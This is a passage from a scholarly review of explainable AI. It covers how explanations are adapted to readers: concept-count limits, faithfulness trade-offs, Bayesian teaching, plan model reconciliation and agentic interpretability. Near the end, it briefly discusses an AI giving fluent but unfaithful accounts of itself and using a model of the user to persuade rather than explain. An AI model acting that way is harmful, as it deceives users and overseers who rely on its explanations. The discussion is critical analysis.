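|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions | Novice | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Four conditions | Expert | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Eight conditions | Novice | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight conditions | Expert | 0.09 | 0.16 |

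The rewritten rule picks out the same flowers, so an expert who understood the original seems unlikely to find the new version almost incomprehensible. The formula also doesn't account for whether the reader knows what a petal is.

*ω*_b describes a person with one number that nobody has measured, as does *p*, the granularity setting in EiX-GNN. Porcedda plots results for a range of *ω*_b values and leaves studies of how users manage complexity to future work. Unlike *p*, *ω*_b is on the same scale as the complexity of the explanation, so an experiment could estimate it by giving people increasingly complex rules and recording where they start to fail.

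The reader almost disappears again in the paper's final score. Porcedda combines the rules with a chart of the most important features, using a formula for two explanations with scores *E*₁ and *E*₂:

total = max(*E*₁, *E*₂) + (1 − max(*E*₁, *E*₂)) × min(*E*₁, *E*₂)

For the recommender, the rules have an average complexity of 4.06, so they score 0.16 for the same novice and 0.82 for the expert. The chart scores 0.81 for everybody, because its score is based on how accurate the recommender remains when it uses only the top features. The total is 0.84 for the novice and 0.97 for the expert. Under this formula, adding an explanation can never lower the total, even for someone who is already overwhelmed. Porcedda recognizes that users can become saturated and suggests limiting the number of explanations in later versions.

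Some systems adjust an explanation's complexity to the user. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes one called COGAM, which balances the explanation's accuracy against the cognitive load of its visual "chunks".

### The limit of 32 concepts

The best-known figure for how many concepts people can handle is 32, from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Earlier methods used far more, and one used all 1,197 concepts in a labelled image collection. One example in the paper explains why a network labelled a picture "bedroom" by adding and subtracting weights for 37 concepts, from "bed" (+4.2) to "flower" (−0.1).

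Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rating of at least 98%. On average, they rated their machine learning experience at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics.

Each participant saw photographs of scenes and guessed which of four labels a network had given each one. The labels were letters, so participants couldn't simply name the scene. They ticked the concepts they could see from a list next to each photograph, and the interface used the ticks to calculate a score for each label. In the instructions, for example, "golf course" started with 3.71 points. Ticking grass added 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while ticking a building, a wall or a road took points away. A photograph with only grass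 and sky therefore scored 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17 for "golf course".

Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each label instead of concepts. The 32-concept group had 50 people, who each judged five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming. The other groups had 25 people each.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognized | Correct label |
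|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognized" is the share of a photograph's concepts that participants ticked. It fell as the lists grew, but it fell more from 8 to 16 concepts than from 16 to 32, with no sudden drop at 32. The length of the list may not be the only cause, because the longer lists added concepts such as "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than "wall" or "sky" even when someone is looking for nothing else.

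Accuracy hardly changed. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the label that scored highest after a participant's ticks as that participant's answer. They had chosen photographs for which perfect ticks would always give the right label, so the errors came from participants missing concepts or ticking absent ones. Because the interface did the arithmetic, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people could combine 32 weights themselves. Participants shown example photographs instead were almost as accurate and took less time. If the reported spreads are differences between participants, the advantage of 8 concepts over examples, 4.8 percentage points, would be smaller than its standard error of nearly 8 points.

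The limit is based mostly on what people said they preferred. In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart showing that larger explanations got more predictions right, and chose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Of the participants, 33% chose 16, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Since there was no option between 32 and 64, a limit of 40 or 50 would fit the results equally well. The recognition task did not test more than 32 concepts.

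The limit applies to all the concepts in a set of explanations for four labels. The explanation for one label may use only some of them. In the practice example, one explanation used eight concepts and another used two. A doctor who reads an explanation of a single diagnosis has a different task from someone who has to check 32 boxes and compare four scores.

Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the recognition results to be similar for machine-learning experts, since finding a chair in a photograph takes no technical knowledge. They think preferences may differ, because a developer debugging a model may accept a longer explanation if it is more accurate. *Explainable agency* (2024), which examines preferences for simple and complex explanations, qualifies its own results in a similar way, since people's preferences probably depend on their aims and a preferred explanation may not help them make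 a better decision. Its second study had only five experts, too few for statistical conclusions.

Later researchers have used the limit without retesting it. Canizales and colleagues treat 32 as a strict upper bound for a single explanation. They report that most of their explanations have eight concepts or fewer, which they describe as the best range for human accuracy. But the original study found that accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between 8 and 32 concepts. Its results support keeping lists short to save readers time and help them notice the concepts present, but they don't establish 32 as a threshold.

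### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" makes sense if the network first detects these objects and then uses them to recognize the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether it is plausible that networks do this by comparing how well models learn the concepts with how well they learn the classes.

They passed images through a network trained on everyday objects and used its activations to train a linear classifier for each concept. Their measure, normalized average precision, is high if a classifier ranks images that contain the concept above those that don't. The normalization makes scores for rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 kinds of scene. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

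Individual explanations showed the same pattern. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". For each of the ten scenes Ramaswamy and colleagues checked, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene. They conclude that such explanations may reflect correlations, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

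The comparison somewhat favors the scenes. The scene scores come from a whole network trained to recognize scenes, while each concept score comes from a linear classifier trained on features learned for another purpose. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference, but even then no whole network was trained to recognize a concept such as a toilet. The results also don't show that people find the same concepts difficult. Most people can probably recognize a toilet at least as easily as a bathroom.

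The images used to produce an explanation can also determine its level of detail. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same units of a network using two image collections. One unit was labelled "plant" using the first collection and "potted plant" using the second, because the collections had different labels. Other disagreements were more serious, such as a unit labelled "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. Someone who adjusts an explanation to a reader can choose only levels of detail for which labelled images exist.

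### Whether a simpler explanation must be less faithful

The most faithful account of a network is a complete description of it, which nobody can take in. Leaving things out makes an explanation easier to grasp but usually less accurate. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the abstractiveness–faithfulness trade-off, following the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who treats it as a minimization problem. The best explanation has the smallest value of

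error + *w* × size

where *error* is how far the explanation departs from the model and *w* is how much each additional unit of size counts against it. Suppose that there are three explanations of the same model, with 4, 16 and 64 concepts.

| Concepts | Error | Total if *w* = 0.001 | Total if *w* = 0.01 | Total if *w* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.136 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
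| 64 | 0.05 | 0.114 | 0.69 | 1.97 |

With these invented errors, the best choice is 64 concepts for the smallest *w*, 16 for the middle one and 4 for the largest. The formula doesn't determine *w*, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation.

Schuster and Boge think the answer depends on the purpose. Researchers debugging a model, or studying a medical model to learn about the signs of a disease, need more faithful detail. A user deciding whether to trust a prediction would generally prefer something more abstract. On this view, *w* can change when the same person changes tasks. The second case is risky, though, because an inaccurate explanation could harm a user who is about to rely on the prediction.

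Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance suggests an exception to Kumar and Ahuja's claim that simplifying an explanation inevitably makes it less faithful. If a network's zebra score is the sum of two activations, someone who knows only the sum can predict that score perfectly. For example, two pictures with activations (3, 1) and (2, 2) both score 4. But if the network also has a horse score, equal to the first activation minus the second, the two pictures score 2 and 0, and nobody could predict those scores from the sum alone. Whether simplifying an explanation makes it less faithful therefore depends on the model and on which of its outputs the explanation has to cover.

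The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's own test is an even more extreme case. It uses only one direction per class, taken from the network's last layer, and reproduces every score exactly apart from a constant. No explanation could be simpler if simplicity is measured by the number of concepts. But the direction for "zebra" just means "whatever raises the zebra score", so a reader learns nothing from it about stripes or hooves. An explanation with few concepts can still be hard to grasp, so the trade-off is only meaningful if *size* measures something that makes explanations hard for people.

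Some of the loss also comes from how a method chooses its concepts. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that compress a network's activations into a few concepts and try to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. These methods can discard small activations that strongly affect the prediction. For example, if an image has activations (10, 0.1) and the class score is 100 times the second activation, dropping that activation changes the activations by only 0.1 but lowers the score from 10 to 0.

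FACE adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

½‖**A** − **UW**ᵀ‖² + *λD*(*h*(**A**)‖*h*(**UW**ᵀ))

Here **A** contains the original activations and **UW**ᵀ is their reconstruction from the concepts. The function *h* turns activations into class probabilities, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A small divergence guarantees similar predictions. For example, if the divergence for a picture is 0.02, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

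Bhusal and colleagues tested this on pictures that the original network had classified correctly. The network still classified all of them correctly when it used activations rebuilt by FACE, but it got only 40% of the trains right with an earlier method, CRAFT. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, which people might find more natural, while FACE's was the fur on the body. FACE also scored better on a measure of how far importance is concentrated in a few concepts, so it was more faithful without needing more complicated explanations.

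A reader might not get the full benefit, because the perfect accuracy comes from passing the rebuilt activations through the network's own classifier, which nobody can do in their head. Kumar and Ahuja chose a weighted sum for their own measure to avoid this problem.

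## Modelling what the explainee knows and expects

Two people with the same vocabulary and tolerance for detail can draw different conclusions from the same explanation if they start with different beliefs about the network. A doctor who assumes that the network uses the signs she would look for will read a saliency map differently from an engineer who suspects that it relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image. An explainee model can represent such beliefs, but the explainer has to find out what they are. In experiments so far, researchers have mostly assumed, averaged or assigned these beliefs.

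### Choosing examples for a modelled learner

Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The explainer wants a learner to reach a particular belief, simulates how the learner would react to each available explanation, and favours the ones that would work. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule as

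*P*_T(*x* | Θ) = *P*_L(Θ | *x*) *P*(*x*) / Σ *P*_L(Θ | *x*′) *P*(*x*′)

Here Θ is the belief the learner should reach, and *x* is an explanation, such as a set of example pictures. *P*_L(Θ | *x*) is the probability the learner would assign to Θ after seeing *x*. *P*(*x*) represents any preference the explainer has regardless of the learner, for instance for short explanations. The sum is over all available explanations *x*′, and *P*_T is the probability that the explainer chooses *x*.

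Suppose a learner is unsure whether a network recognizes zebras by their stripes or by their body shape. The network actually uses stripes. The explainer can show either an ordinary zebra or a striped sofa, both of which the network has labelled "zebra". The ordinary zebra would get this label with a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis. The sofa would get it with a probability of 0.8 if the network uses stripes, but only 0.1 if it uses shape. A learner who starts at 0.5 for "stripes" stays at 0.5 after seeing the zebra, but moves to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 after seeing the sofa. If the explainer has no other preference, it picks each example in proportion to the learner's resulting belief in "stripes", so it picks the sofa with a probability of 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.5) = 0.64. Many methods instead always pick the best explanation, which here is the sofa.

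Another learner gives "shape" a probability of 0.9 and "stripes" only 0.1. One sofa raises the probability of "stripes" to 0.47 and a second raises it to 0.88, which is about where the open-minded learner got with one. The sofa is still the better example for both learners. With only two hypotheses, the same example is always best for both, because an example multiplies a learner's odds by the same ratio (here 0.8 / 0.1) whatever the odds were before. The best example can differ between two people only if they consider more hypotheses or interpret an example differently. For instance, someone who thinks the network labels furniture at random would learn nothing from the sofa.

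The explainer therefore needs to know what the person believes beforehand and how they would revise those beliefs. Yang and colleagues doubt that one learner model can fit everybody, and suggest separate ones for groups such as engineers and clinicians. They also argue that every explanation method has a learner model, even if its developers never mention one. For example, one common method makes a saliency map by hiding parts of a picture and checking whether the network can still identify the class from what remains. In their terms, the learner in this method is the network.

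Their group's experiments also used a machine as the learner. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels a network had given a picture. The program that chose helpful examples used a slightly modified version of the same network as the learner. 66 people saw these examples and saliency maps, while 76 others saw only the picture.

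| Correct predictions | Picture only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly expected the network to be right. The explanations made them better at predicting its mistakes and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. The overall gain depends on the choice of pictures, because the network got twice as many of them wrong as right. With the same rates and a network that is right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower people's overall accuracy at predicting it from about 80% to 75%. They would help overall only if the network were wrong more than about a third of the time.

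Which explanations helped also depended on how familiar the categories were. Saliency maps were most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories, and example pictures were most useful for predicting correct answers in unfamiliar ones. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from examples, but they would already have to know which parts distinguish the breeds to notice that a map highlights the wrong part of the dog.

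Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried the method on seven radiology residents and a medical student. The participants saw four example X-rays with saliency maps, then predicted whether a network had diagnosed a collapsed lung in a new X-ray. On average, they were right in six cases out of eight. Their predictions followed the network's diagnoses even after the researchers controlled for the participants' own diagnoses, which suggests that the explanations helped, but it is hard to say how much without a control group. The study modelled the learner as a copy of the network's decision rule, with four adjustable numbers fitted to the four examples. The method would therefore have chosen the same examples for the student as for a resident with ten years' experience.

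### Information the explainee doesn't already have

Jung and Nardelli measure an explanation by how much it reduces a particular user's uncertainty about the prediction. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (Jung and Nardelli, 2020), the measure is the conditional mutual information, which one can write as

*I*(*e*; *ŷ* | *u*) = *H*(*ŷ* | *u*) − *H*(*ŷ* | *u*, *e*)

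Here *ŷ* is the prediction, *e* is the explanation, and *u* is a summary of the case as the user understands it. *H* is the entropy, the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows what comes after the bar. Two equally likely outcomes give an uncertainty of one bit.

Suppose a network marks a retina photograph "refer" exactly when it detects microaneurysms, which it does in half of all photographs. The explanation is either "microaneurysms present" or "microaneurysms absent". A novice sees nothing in the photograph that helps predict the output, so the explanation reduces the novice's uncertainty from one bit to zero and is worth 1 bit. An eye specialist's diagnosis always agrees with the network's output, so she has no uncertainty to begin with and the same explanation is worth 0 bits.

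However, the novice gets this bit only by knowing that "microaneurysms present" goes with "refer", which the formula assumes. It would give the same value to a green square that appeared next to the same photographs, because it measures how well one signal predicts another, not whether anyone understands either. If the explanation uses vocabulary the novice lacks, the information is available but the novice doesn't take it in. The specialist's zero is also misleading, because she learns from the explanation which sign the network relies on, and she could have predicted every output without knowing that.

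Jung and Nardelli restrict the choice of explanation to a permitted set, partly to keep explanations comprehensible. That set could consist of explanations in the user's vocabulary, but someone would first have to find out what that vocabulary contains.

The measure adapts the content of an explanation to the reader. For numerical predictions, the algorithm looks for a few features that best predict what the reader's background knowledge, *u*, doesn't explain. For example, suppose a risk score equals 3 × age + 2 × blood pressure + weight, where the three features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. For a reader with no background, the best single feature is age, which accounts for 9/14 of the variance. If *u* is already the patient's age, the best feature is blood pressure, which accounts for 4/5 of the remaining variance.

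Before the algorithm can give its first explanation, the user has to supply a value of *u* for every case in the training sample, which could mean hundreds of judgements. The paper's experiment avoids this by simulating the user. The task is to predict the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki, and *u* is the average brightness of nearby pixels, which someone experienced in image processing might consider a sensible summary. *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) lists three properties of an explanation that can be personalized: its complexity, the information it gives about the decision, and its presentation. The value of *u* helps mainly to personalize the information.

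Another approach is to change the model to fit the reader's expectations. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) trains a predictor so that someone who knows *u* has little uncertainty about its output. If users expect a hate-speech detector to react to certain keywords, this training favours a detector that does. Users could predict its outputs more easily, but it might miss abuse that avoids those keywords.

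### Expecting the network to think as we do

The people in the picture experiments seem to have used themselves as a model of the network. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) formalise this idea in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. In their theory, people expect the network to classify a picture as they would before they see an explanation. They then compare the saliency map with the regions they would highlight to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more strongly they believe the network chose it.

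The theory measures the match by cosine similarity. If *e*ᵢ is the importance of pixel *i* in the network's map, and *h*ᵢ is its importance in the map a person would draw for the label *c*, then

sim = Σ *e*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / (√(Σ *e*ᵢ²) √(Σ *h*ᵢ²))

This equals 1 if the two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no highlighted pixels in common. The person then updates their belief about the label by Bayes' rule:

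*P*(*c* | *e*) ∝ *P*(*c*) exp(−*λ*(1 − sim))

*P*(*c*) is the belief before the explanation, and *λ* sets how quickly a map loses influence as the match gets worse. The exponential comes from Roger Shepard's work on how people and animals generalize from one stimulus to similar ones.

A picture shows a barn with a pole beside it, and we treat it as two regions, the building and the pole. A reader is initially 80% sure that the network predicted "barn" rather than "flagpole". The network's map gives the building 0.2 and the pole 0.9. The reader would have highlighted only the building for "barn" and only the pole for "flagpole", so the similarities are 0.22 and 0.98. With *λ* = 3, the exponential is about 0.095 for "barn" and 0.93 for "flagpole". Multiplying by the initial beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.076 and 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.186, so the reader's probability for "flagpole" rises to 0.186 /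 0.262, or 71%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, of which the network had misclassified 59. One group of 41 people predicted the network's labels from the pictures alone, and another 46 people also saw saliency maps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew around the regions they considered important for each label. Without a map, people expected the network to choose the correct label 73% of the time. The maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points for pictures the network got wrong, but worsened them by about 3 points for the others. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people who saw the map did worse than those who didn't.

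The theory's predictions for each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the answers of people who saw the maps. Some of this agreement comes from the answers of the group without maps, which the theory uses as the initial belief for each picture. But the full theory predicted the answers significantly better than those initial beliefs alone. It also beat a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel using absolute differences, though by less.

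Applying the theory requires knowing what the person would expect without an explanation and how they would justify each label. The researchers collected both from other people and averaged them, so the experiment shows that the theory can predict a typical participant's conclusions, but it doesn't show that the theory can predict how two readers' conclusions would differ. They also discarded 95 of the 160 people in one drawing group because their drawings differed too much from the consensus, which a pilot study had suggested was a sign of inattention. Some of these people may have been paying attention but seen the pictures differently, and an explainer would most need to know about readers like them.

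People trained in AI still seem to treat networks as people. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, cite a study in which computer science students on an AI course attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, as non-experts did. They warn that people will fill gaps in an explanation with whatever would explain a human's behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car drives at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the speed limit sign. Someone told only about the speed might conclude that the car ignored the sign, as an impatient driver would. An explainer who anticipates this conclusion can mention the debris.

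### Correcting the explainee's model of a plan

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. A robot's plan can be perfectly good and still look foolish to someone who is mistaken about what the robot can do. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), an explanation corrects just enough of the person's beliefs for the plan to make sense. The robot has a model *M*ᴿ that lists the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The person has a model *M*ᴴ of the same things, which may differ. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a new model *M̂* where

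*C*(π\*, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*)

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan π\* in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. After the explanation, the person cannot find a better plan than the robot's.

The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm (which also lowers the torso), moves, and puts the block down. The person thinks it could pick up the block, move and put it down. If plans are judged by their number of actions, the robot's four-action plan looks worse to the person than this three-action one. The correction "moving requires a tucked arm" rules out the three-action plan, so the shortest possible plan now has four actions. The person still doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso,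 or that tucking the arm lowers it, but doesn't need to. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest such correction a minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by searching through possible corrections, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes as a search over what one could tell the user.

This explanation can fail if the person later learns another true fact. For example, if they learn that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the robot's plan will seem impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define monotonic explanations, which remain valid after any later correction to the person's understanding, but these require more detail.

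The method requires the explainer to have the person's model, written in the same formal language as the robot's. The 2017 paper assumes that this model is available and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach in a second paper, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each had an outdated map of a damaged building and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best possible. Those who asked for an explanation saw corrections to their map and mostly judged correctly.

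The researchers had drawn the maps, so they knew exactly what each player believed, and nobody had to learn a new concept to understand that rubble was blocking a corridor. Even so, when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map, players asked for explanations about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, because players lost only a few points for asking and more for a wrong judgement. But someone can also have all the right beliefs and not see what follows from them, and Chakraborti and colleagues take the requests partly as a sign that people find it hard to work out the best route.

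Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, drop the assumption that the robot knows what the person believes and assume instead that the person's model is the robot's model with some details missing. For example, a rover on Mars returns to its lander before sampling a rock, and an operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover returns because sampling requires a battery level above 75%. The operator may be unaware of up to four details: the three battery thresholds in the rover's model (25%, 50% and 75%) and whether its store is full. Each detail can be known or unknown, so there are up to 16 possible levels of understanding.

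The robot uses the question to narrow these down, because someone who knew the 75% rule would not have asked it. It then looks for an explanation that would satisfy the least informed people who might have asked. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such an explanation also answers the question for anyone who knows more. Here, the explanation only has to mention the 75% rule.

Like EiX-GNN, this method runs from coarse to fine, but it uses the person's own question as evidence of their level, so nobody has to choose a value of *p* by hand. Its idea of ignorance is narrower, though, because it allows for missing details but not false beliefs, which the paper leaves for an extension. It measures the length of an explanation by the number of corrections, although Sreedharan and colleagues note that mental load and familiarity with the concepts could also matter. An explanation for the least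 informed person will logically answer an expert's question, but it may include facts the expert already knows.

Later work also addresses the problem that the user's model is unknown. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that suit several possible user models at once. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows its user's model, because describing all of one's beliefs to a robot would be cumbersome. Its method explains differences without representing the user's model explicitly. Deep networks add the problem of obtaining *M*ᴿ. A planner's rules are already written down, but a network's concepts and their effects must be extracted before they can be compared with anyone's beliefs.

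### Novices, experts and two kinds of expertise

Experts often misjudge what a novice knows, even when they try to take it into account. In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 60 researchers who had worked on a robot learning algorithm or related methods. They asked for an explanation for lay users, of any length. Nineteen replied, and nine gave complete, usable answers. Nearly all the explanations contained concepts that the experts had not explained and that the lay users who read them did not understand.

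Nine experts on one algorithm are a small sample, and people who answer such a request may be unusually willing to explain things, which would make the result more striking. Most considered the algorithm only moderately complex. Their explanations were generally not long, so a limit on length would not have solved the problem. Beierling and colleagues propose starting from what users misunderstand. For example, people who train a robot with rewards may give some just to encourage it, and the robot then puts too much weight on whatever it was doing at the time. A user who makes this mistake needs to know what a reward does, but not how the algorithm calculates the robot's next movement.

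A larger study compared two subjects that people know to different degrees. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% had said that they knew more about the first task. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction with or without an explanation, and could then change their answer. Wang and Yin tested four types of explanation:

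- how important each feature is to the model in general
- how much each feature contributed to this prediction
- similar past cases
- changes to the case that would reverse the prediction

They wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction achieved more of the aims than the other types did. Explanations that showed what changes would reverse a prediction supposedly resemble the way people explain decisions to each other, but they did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree, even on this task.

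This suggests that explanations help more when people know something about the subject. But the comparison is between predicting crime and predicting tree species, which differ in many other ways, not between experts and novices on the same task. Thinking that one knows more about crime than about forests is also far less than expertise in criminology.

In their questionnaire, Wang and Yin asked about familiarity with the task separately from technical and algorithmic literacy. A reader can be an expert in one and a novice in the other, and a single figure for expertise would hide this difference. Suppose an explanation of the retina network gives a TCAV score of 0.9 for "HMA" at grade 1. The doctor knows what HMA is, but she might think that 90% of grade 1 patients have it. The engineer wouldn't make that mistake but doesn't know what HMA is.

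Domain expertise brings expectations as well as concepts. In the X-ray experiment, when the network had found a collapsed lung, participants who had diagnosed one themselves were more likely to predict the network's diagnosis correctly. A specialist with confident views about which signs matter may assume that the network agrees. According to the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto, only a map that looked very different from her own would then change her mind. Expertise in machine learning might make someone more suspicious of such agreement but, judging by the computer science students whom Jacovi and colleagues mention, it does not do so reliably.

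Research on teaching suggests that adding explanations for novices to everything can hinder more advanced learners. The educational psychologists Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and their colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. In one of their experiments, explanatory text in a wiring diagram helped inexperienced electrical trainees, but once the trainees had more experience, they did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to ignore text in front of them, and that comparing it with what they already know takes up working memory.

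If this carries over to explanations of networks, the explanation most informative to the least informed reader is not the best one for everybody. A definition of "microaneurysm" next to each prediction would help the engineer but slow the doctor down. Jung and Nardelli's measure gives redundant information a value of zero, but the reversal effect implies that its value can be negative. But the experiments measured how well people learned a skill, and someone who glances at an explanation of a single prediction may find it easier to skip the parts they don't need.

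### Updating the model during a conversation

An explainer who doesn't know what someone believes can start with a guess and revise it. Suppose a program starts with a 50% probability that an engineer can recognize microaneurysms. It shows the engineer two photographs and asks which one contains them. Someone who has the concept answers correctly 95% of the time, and anyone else guesses and is right half the time. After one correct answer, the probability that the engineer has the concept rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) = 0.66, and after three in a row it is 0.87. If the first answer is wrong, it falls to 0.09. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) similarly approximates a person's model from the arguments that the person and the agent have exchanged in conversation, and represents the uncertainty as a probability distribution.

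A person's understanding changes with every sentence of an explanation, and so does what they want to know. The engineer may begin by asking what "HMA" means, and the answer may lead them to ask why a sign of severe disease counts towards grade 1. In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) call the thing to be explained a "moving target", which the explainer and explainee settle on together through what they call co-construction. They consider it a mistake to think of adaptation as reading off a person's characteristics. Many systems describe the explainee by variables such as role, expertise and personality, and set these before the conversation begins.

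Their framework relies on two activities. Monitoring means watching for signs that the partner has or hasn't understood, such as a question, a hesitation or an attempt to rephrase. Scaffolding means giving support that matches the partner's present level and withdrawing it when they can manage without. Withdrawing support would also deal with the reversal effect, since the explanation would drop the definition of "HMA" once the engineer no longer needed it. However, the framework is conceptual and based on research into human conversation, and it provides no formula for turning a hesitation into a new estimate of what someone knows.

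The explainer may also be wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can correct either the person's model or the robot's. The dialogue starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not expect, and a language model processes what they say to each other. With the retina network, a one-way method could only have taught the doctor why the network used the sign at grade 1, whereas in a two-way exchange her objection could have led someone to correct the network.

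In 2025, Been Kim, who had led the work on CAVs, and several colleagues proposed what they call "agentic interpretability". A language model would build up a picture of the user through conversation and use it to help the user understand the model, instead of researchers inspecting the model from outside. Kim and her colleagues compare this to a good teacher, whose success depends on what the student has understood. They hope that models could even teach people concepts that no human has had before.

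The researchers who proposed this approach acknowledge two weaknesses. A conversation that follows one person's questions will leave things out, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the explanation they receive, and an experimenter can't easily tell whether a user understood because the explanation was good or because they learn quickly. Replacing the users with other language models would make the conversations easier to repeat, but this only helps if those models respond as people do.

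An explanation given in conversation may also be unfaithful. A researcher computes a CAV explanation from the network's activations, but in a conversation the account comes from the system whose behaviour is in question. That account may be fluent and well adapted to the listener without describing what the system computes. If it is false, an accurate picture of the user makes the problem worse, because it helps the system to persuade as much as to explain. In the equation for Bayesian teaching, Θ is whatever the explainer wants the learner to believe, and the calculation is the same whether or not Θ is true.

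## Whether the explainee can learn a concept they lack

If an explanation depends on a concept that someone lacks and that nobody can define in their terms, adapting the explanation to what they already know doesn't help, and the explainer has to teach the concept. On this reading, assimilability is learnability, measured by how much teaching a particular person needs before they can use the concept. For example, the engineer who maintains the retina network might learn to recognize microaneurysms from a few labelled photographs.

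Doctors can already teach that concept, but a model that outperforms people may use concepts that nobody can teach because nobody has them. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with the 37th move of their second game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human Go players have improved since then by breaking with traditional strategies. People can evidently learn something from a stronger program's play, but their improvement doesn't show which of the program's concepts they learned, if any.

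### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them. AlphaZero is a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Many of its concepts are familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network was not trained on human games.

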